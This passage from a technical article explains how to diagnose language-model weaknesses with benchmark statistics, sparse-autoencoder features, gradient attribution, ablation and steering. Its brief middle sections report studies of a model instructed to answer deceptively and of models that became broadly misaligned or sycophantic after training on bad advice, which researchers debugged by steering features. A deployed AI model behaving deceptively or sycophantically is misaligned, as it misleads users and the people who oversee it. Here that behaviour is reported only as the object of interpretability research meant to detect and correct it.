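Here $\theta_m$ is the skill of the model, $b_i$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A researcher studying one model's weaknesses would estimate $b_i$ without that model or its close relatives, because relatives' errors overlap. Ali compared 276 pairs of models and found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were still one of the two most similar pairs after using the formula to account for skill and difficulty.

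Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real weakness. If every model is bad at dates, difficulty ratings from other models will be high for questions about dates, and the adjusted gap will shrink towards zero even though dates are the cause. The adjusted gap measures whether this model does worse than others on the concept, so detecting a weakness that all models share requires human ratings or specially written questions.

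Some benchmarks favor questions that models get wrong. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, made a benchmark for finding security holes in code by generating examples and testing them on frontier models. AWS made examples harder when models classified them correctly and excluded the easy ones, according to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026). A low score on this benchmark is partly a result of that selection, so it can't be compared directly with a score on ordinary code.

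### Wording, answer order and time to think

A model may fail a sound question only when it appears in one particular form. The simplest check is to write several paraphrases with the same answer. If the model fails just one, the wording is the likely cause and a better prompt may fix the failure, but if it fails them all, the wording is probably not the cause. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a similar benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, which tests whether models can solve simple tasks and slight variations of them every time.

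Some models also favour a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. Ali found that Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies, doing well when the correct option was at A and worse than random guessing when it was anywhere else. If the correct answers to the questions on some concept were all at C and D, the model would look weak on that concept. Ali therefore moved the options so that the correct one appeared at each of the four letters in turn. Errors that persist wherever the correct option is placed point to a gap in knowledge rather than a letter preference.

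A strict way to score these rotations is to count a question as correct only if the model gets all four right. A model that guesses with fixed preferences then succeeds with probability $p_A p_B p_C p_D$, which can't exceed $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. But a model that knows the answer can fail because of one slip or one badly formatted reply. In Ali's experiment, only 1.3% of replies couldn't be read as a single answer, but they counted as wrong and affected 217 of the 500 questions.

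Paraphrases and rotations show whether an irrelevant change matters, while minimal pairs test a suspected factor by using items that differ only in that factor. To test whether dates cause a failure, one item might be "Mia read 12 pages on 3 May and 15 on 4 May. How many did she read in total?" and the other "Mia read 12 pages at home and 15 at school. How many did she read in total?" Both require the same sum. If the model fails both, the dates aren't needed to explain the failure.

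Suppose that in 200 such pairs, the model fails only the version with dates in 30 pairs and only the version without them in 10. The other 160 pairs, where it gets both right or both wrong, don't favour either version. If dates made no difference, the 40 remaining pairs should split about evenly, and the chance that 30 or more would be failures on the version with dates is about 1 in 900. Pairing also controls for most of the variation in item difficulty, because the two versions of each item are almost identical.

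The AWS benchmark applies the same principle to code. Help Net Security reports that nearly 7,000 of its examples come in vulnerable and safe versions that differ by a small change. A model that calls every suspicious-looking program vulnerable will be right about the vulnerable version and wrong about the safe one. That error would not show up if the benchmark contained only vulnerable programs.

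It is hard to change only one thing in a test. According to TecnoAndroid's report on a second Stanford paper, translating a safety test can also make a question vaguer or accidentally harder. A worse result in Italian might then reflect a weaker model or a worse question. Even a perfect minimal pair, like any other change of wording, doesn't show which internal feature mediates the effect.

It is also worth checking whether a failure disappears when the model has time to reason, which helped models recall stored facts in the study by Calderon and colleagues. If it does, the model has what it needs to answer, and the search for an internal cause should concentrate on the answers it gives without reasoning. Repeated attempts can give similar information. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol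 was right on 79% of attempts but solved 91% of the questions at least once in four attempts, so many of its failures were lapses on questions it could solve. This reasoning works poorly for multiple choice, because a model guessing at random among four options will be right at least once in four attempts 68% of the time.

### How many features would pass by luck

Once the items and the format are sound, a researcher can ask which SAE features go with failure. Suppose the dictionary has 65,000 features, and a feature passes if a link as strong as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If no feature had anything to do with failure, about 3,250 would still pass:

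$$65{,}000 \times 0.05 = 3{,}250$$

Many would come with plausible labels, and someone who reads through 3,250 of them will find a good story.

One remedy is to test fewer features. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which concepts are relevant to each benchmark. It judged 4.9% to 34.5% of the concepts in Llama's dictionary relevant, depending on the benchmark. Testing a twentieth as many features cuts the expected number that pass by chance to a twentieth, provided the selection ignores which questions the model failed.

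In held-out confirmation, the most intuitive safeguard, researchers choose features on one half of the questions and test only those features on the other half. If 3,250 features passed the first test by luck, about 160 would also pass a second test at the 5% level, so it helps to carry forward only a short list. With 20 candidates, about one would pass by luck. The two halves must also be independent. The medical benchmark in *From Small to Large* contains ten pairs of questions with identical wording before the answer options, and splitting a pair between the halves would partly repeat the first test. Sampling can also link questions. When Ali gave all the questions in one pass the same random seed, the model answered groups of them right or wrong together for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

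Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that have no real link to the outcome. The usual procedure, due to the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the features by p-value, the probability of a link at least that strong if there were none. To select 100 of 65,000 features at a 10% rate, the hundredth smallest p-value must be at most

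$$\frac{100}{65{,}000} \times 0.10 \approx 0.00015$$

which is far stricter than 0.05. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain favourable ways, and SAE features often overlap.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, handles the overlap with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals, but the procedure creates them without using the outcome, so they add no information about it. A statistical model then predicts the outcome from originals and copies together, giving each a weight, and every feature gets the score

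$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the original and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ that of its copy. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are luck. The procedure picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

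where $\#$ means "the number of" and $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He kept the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features and selected 129 of them at a 10% target. The threshold was 0.158, so the formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

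The result is less solid than the formula implies. The guarantee requires knowing the distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximated with a bell curve, although SAE features are zero most of the time. It also holds only on average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 could be false. A feature can miss the threshold because there was too little data or because another feature carries the same information, so his conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious doesn't follow. He reports accuracy only on the sentences used for fitting. The outcome he used was whether a review was positive. Applying the method to a weakness would mean replacing that label with whether Pythia judged the review correctly.

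Even a flawless version would not establish a cause, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that association "does not necessarily imply causal importance". All of these procedures test whether a link is due to chance, so a confounded link can pass them. In the example with dates, a feature that is active on dates would predict failure in every new sample of questions with the same mix of difficulty. It would pass held-out confirmation and, with enough questions, false discovery control. A knockoff analysis would probably select it too, unless difficulty was among the variables. Adding difficulty would remove that confound but not an unmeasured one, and there is a mathematical proof that observation alone doesn't determine the effect of an intervention.

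## Why a feature that predicts failure may not control it

Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are equal on every natural prompt. Its output $y$, also a number, could come from either one.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output if $y = h_2$ | Output if $y = h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A natural prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Another natural prompt | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The same prompt with $h_1$ set to 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

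On natural prompts, $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly whether the output comes from $h_1$ or $h_2$. But editing $h_1$ changes the output only if the output comes from $h_1$.

More natural prompts don't help, because each one adds another row in which the last two columns agree. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, and there are none here. Only the edited row distinguishes the two models, and no natural prompt produces it. Many other models also fit the observations. For example, $y = 4h_2 - 3h_1$ gives the same output on every natural prompt, yet raising $h_1$ by 1 lowers the output by 3. So we can't even tell from the observations whether an edit to $h_1$ would raise or lower the output.

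This matters because people often choose SAE features by how well they predict something and then use them to control it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes a standard way to steer a model, which is to find the feature that best predicts a concept and increase its strength. The case with $y = h_2$ comes from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which proves that the problem isn't limited to toy models.

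### What natural prompts leave undetermined

Let $H$ be all the activations at the SAE's layer, and let $F(H)$ be a number that the rest of the model computes from them, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Let $V$ be the span of the differences between the values $H$ takes on natural prompts. In the two-number model, $V$ is the diagonal line along which $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise together.

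Now choose a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and a natural prompt with activations $x_1$, and define a second function:

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every natural prompt, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ produce identical observations. But if an edit changes the activations by $\bar{u}$ on average, its average effect under $F_\zeta$ differs from its effect under $F$ by $\bar{u}^\top\zeta$. With $F = h_2$ and $\zeta = (1, -1)$, for example, $F_\zeta$ is $h_1$, and the effect of adding 1 to $h_1$ goes from 0 to 1. If any part of $\bar{u}$ lies outside $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ gives any effect you like:

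$$\bar{u} \notin V \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the observations are compatible with every effect in } \mathbb{R}$$

This non-identification proposition applies to any score that depends only on natural activations and outputs, including correlations, rank tests, probe coefficients and the knockoff scores that Enkhbayar used. The same reasoning applies to the concept scores in Competency Gaps, because two models that give the same answers on every natural prompt also get the same questions right.

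The proposition assumes that the output is a fixed, smooth function of the activations and that the edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. It also assumes that the outcome researchers compare features with is that same output, apart from rescaling and random noise, and that edits and gradients have finite average squared size. Most importantly, it assumes that the set of possible functions includes $F$ plus any linear term. This last assumption would fail if someone knew in advance that $h_1$ had no route to the output, because they could then rule out $y = h_1$ without an experiment.

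The proposition also doesn't apply when the edit lies inside $V$, and a large, varied set of prompts might make $V$ much bigger. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and used at most eleven prompts from each group for evaluation. $V$ therefore had at most ten dimensions in each group, while the activation at a single token had between 768 and 4,096 in the models they used. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside $V$. Guo and colleagues point out that these figures describe their sample and don't show that natural activations in general vary in so few directions.

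Real SAE features are rarely perfectly correlated, although an SAE can spread one concept over several features that tend to activate together. If two features differ on only one prompt in a thousand, almost all the evidence for telling them apart comes from that prompt.

### What gradients add

A researcher with the model's weights doesn't need to infer $F$ from observations, because the weights define it. The gradient $\nabla F$ lists how fast the output changes as each activation changes. If $y = h_2$, the gradient is $(0, 1)$, which shows that $h_1$ has no effect.

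Multiplying the gradient by a planned edit gives the edit's attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the edit makes on a given prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. One backward pass, from the output back through the layers, computes the whole gradient, so one pass per prompt is enough to screen every feature in the dictionary. Ablating each feature separately would take 131,072 runs per prompt for the largest SAE in the experiments. The method requires access to the weights, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it.

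### Three reasons why a probe and a gradient disagree

A probe can also give a prediction for an edit. Fit a straight line to the output against the feature's score, then multiply the slope by the average edit. If the output is 2 higher for each extra unit of the feature, the line implies that adding one unit will raise the output by 2. Guo and colleagues call this prediction the probe-implied change, $\rho$, and prove that it differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

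$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \mathsf{s} + \mathsf{c} - \mathsf{e}$$

The Stein residual $\mathsf{s}$ arises when the probe fits a straight line to a curved output. Suppose an activation $x$ is always −1 or 1 and the output is $x^3$. The probe's line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term $\mathsf{c}$ arises when other activations vary with the feature in natural prompts but stay fixed during the edit. In the two-number model with $y = h_2$, the probe attributes $h_2$'s effect to $h_1$, so it predicts a change of 1 when the true change is 0. The other activation can also be at a different token. A probe that uses only the last token predicts no change from ablating a feature that is never active there, even if the feature matters a great deal earlier in the prompt.

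The edit-gradient covariance $\mathsf{e}$ arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it. In steering, the edit is the same on every prompt, so this term is zero. In ablation, the edit depends on how active the feature was. Suppose $x$ is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, the output is $x^2/4$, and we set $x$ to zero. On the first half, the slope and the edit are both 0. On the second half, the slope is 1 and the edit is −2. The attribution is the average of slope times edit, which is −1. Multiplying the average edit of −1 by the average slope of ½ would give only −½.

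It is instructive to compare both predictions with the change that actually occurs in these examples:

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $h_1 = h_2$ | $h_2$ | add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

Attribution is exactly right only in the two-number model, and the probe happens to be right for the ablation in the last row. A gradient gives the slope at the starting point, but the slope may change over the course of a full-sized edit. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether attribution is more accurate than a probe on real edits.

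### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, and adding two numbers. They chose features using FDFI, which scores how much each feature helps to predict the output while accounting for correlations between features. They used 7,063 prompts to choose the features and 1,755 others to run the tests. The outcome measure was the log-probability of the right answer.

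For steering at the last token, the attribution of an FDFI-selected feature was typically only 3–5% of the probe's slope. When the features with the steepest slopes were steered instead, the slopes overstated the real effects by a factor of about 130 to 400. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 of these features and was almost exactly the right size. This mainly confirms that the calculation works, because a gradient is bound to predict the effect of a small enough step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent.

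Ablating single features is a harder test. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing the direction at random, because it used only the last token and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for 29–37% of the selected features, despite their non-negligible attribution. Nearly all of these features were never active on the last token.

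Guo and colleagues also tried a fairer probe, which averaged each feature over all the prompt's tokens. The blind spot almost disappeared, so the gap between 17–35% and 91–97% overstates the limits of probes. But this probe's prediction still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16–54% of features.

Gradients predicted the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.94 or higher in GPT-2 and Llama, but at just under 0.6 in the Gemma models. The probe's correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.42.

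FDFI's ranking of features can be misleading, as one prompt shows. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Of the 39 features FDFI had selected for this task, ablating the top-ranked one raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the first edit was four times as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that attribution must have done better than FDFI on the task. On the two other prompts they show from this task, ablating the 23rd feature again had more effect than ablating the first, but it raised the right answer's probability by less than 0.015.

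They also compared methods for choosing up to ten features to ablate together on new prompts. Features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than features chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but a smaller one on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall advantage could be due to the particular tasks.

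Research on steering supports the same conclusion. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, scored features by how well their effect on the output matches the words they are supposed to promote. Discarding features with low scores made steering more successful in two Gemma 2 models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores did not work best for several steering methods and tasks.

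### A steep gradient is not enough either

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, using the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively, asked it whether statements were true or false, and counted how many answers changed when they ablated 16 SAE features at a time.

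| Features ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Directions most similar to the probe's | 6.1% |
| Steepest gradients | 5.4% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Chosen by similarity to the probe and strength of activation | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

With 54 features that were high in both rankings, the figure rose to 27%. The poor result for gradients does not necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, because the two teams ranked features differently. Tiwari and colleagues used the average steepness of the gradient alone, whereas attribution multiplies the gradient by the change the edit makes to the feature. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, however sensitive the model would be to it. Tiwari and colleagues themselves mention inactive features as one possible explanation.

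The 17.6% result also shows that a probe can help find influential features if the selection accounts for how active they are. These results come from one model, one layer and one kind of task, so the exact percentages may differ in other settings.

### How far an attribution can be trusted

In Guo and colleagues' steering tests, attribution became less accurate as the steps grew. When they moved activations by a feature's highest observed strength, the attribution was off by more than half its own value for 4–24% of the FDFI-selected features. At five times that distance, this rose to 65–74%.

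Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the same kind of error in activation patching. Write $\delta$ for the change in an activation. The error is then

$$\underbrace{F(a+\delta) - F(a)}_{\text{real effect}} - \underbrace{\delta^\top \nabla F(a)}_{\text{attribution}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 F(a)\,\delta + \text{a remainder}$$

where $\nabla^2 F$ describes how the gradient itself changes. Most of the error comes from the way later layers respond to the edit, so examining the edited component alone won't reveal it. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, mostly on attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects.

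Errors of this size can hide an important component. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest real effect on a task that involves completing sentences with the right name. Attribution understated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so anyone who tested only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Zhang and Wang suggest calculating a warning score by dividing the size of the $\nabla^2 F$ term by the size of the attribution. A score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate, and this head scored 1.32.

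Adding the $\nabla^2 F$ term to the estimate usually helps, and it moved this head up to 12th. But in the small model Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the same task from 22% to 47%, because the edit was too large for the formula to estimate accurately. Splitting the edit into five steps reduced the error to 18%. Attribution is best used to choose which features to test, and a real edit is needed to confirm the result.

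An attribution is also specific to a particular edit. If a feature is inactive on the last token of every prompt, setting it to zero there changes nothing, so that edit has an attribution of zero. Adding the feature's direction at the same token may still have a large effect. Setting a feature to its average is a third kind of edit, which switches the feature on in prompts where it was off. A claim that a feature matters is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the token, the size of the change and the feature's resulting value.

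Even if ablating a feature has a large, correctly predicted effect, that doesn't explain a failure. Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions Turkey, and a model often gets questions about Turkey wrong. Ablating the feature might change nearly all of those answers because the model no longer has the subject of the question. The feature could be working properly while the error arises elsewhere. Guo and colleagues likewise say that attribution doesn't establish whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, or the only mechanism behind it.

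A large effect also doesn't mean that the edit corrects anything. In the comparison of feature sets, an ablation that lowered the right answer's probability counted as much as one that raised it. In the "Turkish" example, the ablation raised the right answer's probability but didn't change which answer the model ranked first. Most edits to the error-predicting features in Gemma 3 also left the answer wrong. Tiwari and colleagues' edits did change answers, but nearly always in one direction, regardless of the facts. When they ablated 16 features that were high in both rankings, 86 of 800 answers went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

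## Testing a feature by changing it

A useful test of a feature needs a prediction that could turn out wrong. An experimenter who ablates a feature and counts any change in the outputs as support will confirm nearly every feature.

Take an invented case. A model often fails questions that contain dates, and one SAE feature, active on the dates, predicts the failures even among equally hard questions. The experimenter suspects that this feature pushes a wrong answer up. A full test has six steps:

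1. State the prediction and what would refute it. Here, setting the feature to zero should raise the margin on failed date questions by more than the same edit to comparable features does. If the comparable features do as well, or the margin falls, the prediction is wrong.
2. Rank the candidate features and keep a short list.
3. Choose the edit, including its size, its direction and the tokens it applies to.
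4. Choose the comparison features before seeing any results.
5. Measure the effect on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Repeat the test with the questions reworded.

An unchanged margin is harder to interpret than a fall, because other parts of the model can make up for the missing feature.

### Ranking the candidates

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI uses attribution to find features behind bad behaviour. Their SAEs typically have 2 million features. One of the models they studied, after training on inaccurate health information, also behaved badly on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of answers from it, each pair containing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. For every feature they then estimated how much harder the model would find it to produce an answer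 if the feature went back to its average:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is high when the answer is improbable. The score is large when the feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. They averaged the score over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's. This subtraction largely cancels whatever helps the model produce any answer.

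They then steered with each of the 100 highest-scoring features, and GPT-5 graded the results. This set contained more features that shifted the behaviour than the set of 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The same was true, with 148 pairs, of a second model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

This design would also suit benchmark questions that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. The right and wrong answers come from the same prompt, so the question's difficulty can't explain the difference between them.

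Arad and colleagues screen features with a real edit instead. They distinguish features that read the input from features that change the output. First they apply the model's final matrix to a feature's direction, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether a token on the list becomes likely:

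$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the best-placed token on the list, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the number of tokens the model can write.

Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One early feature was active on the word "primary", and strong steering with it made the model write "school school school", as if continuing from that word. A late feature promoted "hair", and moderate steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

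Arad and colleagues improved steering by removing features with an output score below 0.01, which were about 60% of the total. Removing the same number at random did not help. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the best filter multiplied the score of their unfiltered run by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at another. They report a larger improvement, two- to threefold, because they compare their filtered features with the AxBench team's published scores, which their unfiltered run already beat.

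The output score helps diagnose a weakness if the suspected feature promotes a particular wrong word. It can miss features in the middle layers, which scored low on both measures. Such a feature could still cause a failure through how later layers respond to it.

### Features that match but never activate

The first step is an easier check of whether the feature is active on the failed questions at all. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how a feature can look right and fail this check. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 known inputs into 8 numbers. The network represented 22 of the inputs and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs on the 8 numbers and matched each of the 22 inputs to the SAE feature with the most similar direction.

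In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were inert, meaning that they never activated when their input was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a good SAE, 2 of 22 were inert. The paper's abstract describes the 17 as having passed a similarity threshold of 0.90, but some of the 22 matches fell below it. In a later run under stricter computing settings, 18 matches in the poor SAE passed the threshold, and 3 of those were inert. The good SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22.

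Both of the good SAE's inert matches had a similarity above 0.999. The network had stored two inputs in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single feature for that line. Since feature strengths can't fall below zero, the feature was active for one input and never for the other, so ablating it had no effect on the second input. But steering with it in the negative direction changed the second input's output 310 times as much as it changed the others on average.

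Bal also tried 83 concepts on GPT-2. Only 7 had a match above a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of these matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### What each edit can answer

Bal's feature was useless for one kind of edit and powerful for another because ablation tests whether a feature is needed for an output, while steering tests whether strengthening it is enough to produce that output. In the table, $z_i$ is the feature's current strength, $\bar{z}_i$ its average, $z_i^*$ its strength in another run, $m_i$ its highest observed strength, and $\alpha$ a number the experimenter chooses.

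| Edit | New activation | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $x - z_i d_i$ | Is the feature needed here? | Other components compensate, or zero is an abnormal value |
| Mean ablation | $x + (\bar{z}_i - z_i)\,d_i$ | Is its departure from the average needed here? | The edit switches the feature on where it was off |
| Activation patching | $x + (z_i^* - z_i)\,d_i$ | Is the feature's difference between two prompts enough to change the answer? | The prompts differ in other ways, or their tokens don't line up |
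| Steering | $x + \alpha m_i d_i$ | Is more or less of the feature enough here? | A strong push in almost any direction changes the text |

The result of editing a feature applies only to the prompts, tokens and edit tested. Suppose a model answers wrongly whenever feature A or feature B is active. When both are active, ablating just one doesn't correct the answer, so neither is necessary. Yet on a prompt where both are off, steering with either one causes the failure. Now suppose the model answers wrongly only when A and B are both active. Ablating either one corrects the answer, but steering with A on a prompt without B does nothing. An experimenter who only ablates or only steers can therefore miss a real cause.

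Whether to set a feature to zero or to its average depends on how often the feature is active. A feature with strength 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.1, so the two ablations are almost identical wherever it is active. If a feature always stays between 9 and 11, later layers don't normally receive a zero from it, so setting it to its average is the milder edit.

Patching works best with minimal pairs. The experimenter can take the feature's strength from "Mia read 12 pages at home" and put it into the version with dates. If the model then answers correctly, changing the feature's strength was enough to correct the answer. Patching in the other direction tests whether the change is enough to spoil a correct answer. Some researchers instead take the replacement from an unrelated prompt, which they call resample ablation. The result then depends on which prompt they draw.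 McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 replacement prompts and found that the results varied widely between them.

### When the model compensates

To study what happens after an ablation, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the original answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports something similar in GPT-2 Small. After researchers ablated three attention heads that copy a name into the answer, two heads that normally work against such copying accounted for 39% of the compensation.

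To measure this self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two numbers. The first is the head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. The second is how far the logit actually falls when they ablate the head. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, then

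$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary training text, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit was even higher than before the ablation.

Perhaps 30% of the repair happens without any other head or MLP changing its output. Before the final matrix, the model divides the activation by a measure of the activation's overall size. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The remaining contributions grew on every such token after zero ablation, on 99% after mean ablation and on 91% after resample ablation. The measured importance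 of a component therefore depends partly on the kind of ablation.

SAE features bring two further kinds of redundancy, because the SAE may split one concept over several features and the model may hold the same information at several tokens. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant, the characters it plays and the characters in its stories. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed behaviour they already knew was related to it. They switched to steering in both directions, adding and subtracting twice the feature's highest observed strength at every token. Adding a signal can change behaviour even when other features carry the same signal.

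A null result from ablating one feature doesn't rule it out as a cause. The next step is to ablate several related features together, at all the tokens where they are active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that features whose directions closely resemble a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so similarity to a probe is one way to find related features. If the joint ablation also has no more effect than the comparison edits, that is fairly strong evidence that the group isn't the cause, though later layers could still be compensating.

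Steering can't fully replace ablation, because it can't show that a feature was needed. It may also work through a route the model doesn't normally use. A strong enough push has visible effects whatever its direction, as Danilov and colleagues found in a control experiment. They kept a feature if a judge model detected the same effect in at least 10 of 12 texts, in at least two of six groups. When they put 50 random directions per layer through the same test, 72% passed at the early layer, 60% at the middle one and 40% at the late one.

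A feature's specific effect is more informative than whether it passed the test. Most of the random directions had vague or inconsistent effects. None of the 86 that passed made a character behave like the assistant, whereas 15 of the 529 real features did. If random directions had this effect as often as real features in the same layer, we would expect three or four cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3%. This is reasonable evidence that the effect isn't a by-product of making a large change to the model's activations.

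### The size, place and sign of the edit

Danilov and colleagues chose twice the highest observed strength to make the effects easy to read, and they acknowledge that such activations are abnormal. When they later measured how steering moves the model's activations, they used strengths of a quarter and a half of a typical peak. A test of a weakness should likewise begin inside the feature's normal range, because the aim is to explain failures that occur there. Even within that range, steering may produce a combination of activations that no natural prompt produces, as with the edited prompt in the two-number model.

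An edit can also drop the SAE's reconstruction error $e$. Arad and colleagues' steering does this because they decode the whole edited SAE code, so their output score includes the effect of losing $e$. All features in one layer lose the same $e$ on the same prompt, so the loss probably affects the features' ranking less than their scores. Bal's GPT-2 audit uses the SAE's reconstruction in both the edited and the unedited run. That makes the comparison fair, but the result then describes a model running on the reconstruction. Keeping $e$ in both runs, as Guo and colleagues do, is simpler.

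The result can depend on which tokens are edited. Danilov and colleagues found three features that could make the assistant take over from a character mid-conversation, but only when the steering covered at least part of a later user message. They would have missed this effect if they had steered only while the model was writing its replies. In the date example, it would make sense to edit the date tokens and the last token of the question in separate runs.

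The sign is just as important. Similarity scores usually ignore it, since a direction and its opposite lie on the same line. Bal's first steering code also ignored it and pushed every matched feature upward. In a test case where the match pointed the other way, the measured effect was exactly zero, because the network's output can't go negative. Steering with the correct sign had a clear effect.

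A failure can also come from a feature that is too weak. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers looked for the features that weakened most when a model was trained on bad advice. They found that several of these features were related to a helpful assistant and promoted aligned behaviour. Ablating such a feature would make the failure worse, so the test should strengthen it instead.

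Testing both signs also helps separate the feature's effect from general disturbance. Suppose weakening a feature changes the margin by +0.5 and strengthening it by the same amount changes the margin by −0.1. Half the difference between these changes, 0.3, is the part that reverses with the sign of the edit. Their average, +0.2, is the part both edits share, and it is weak evidence of whether the feature raises or lowers the margin.

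### Comparing the feature with others

Now suppose that the model gives a wrong answer to a new date question, with a margin of −1.2. Ablating the selected feature moves the margin by +0.5. Ablating random features that are active on the same question moves it by +0.3 on average. The specific effect is

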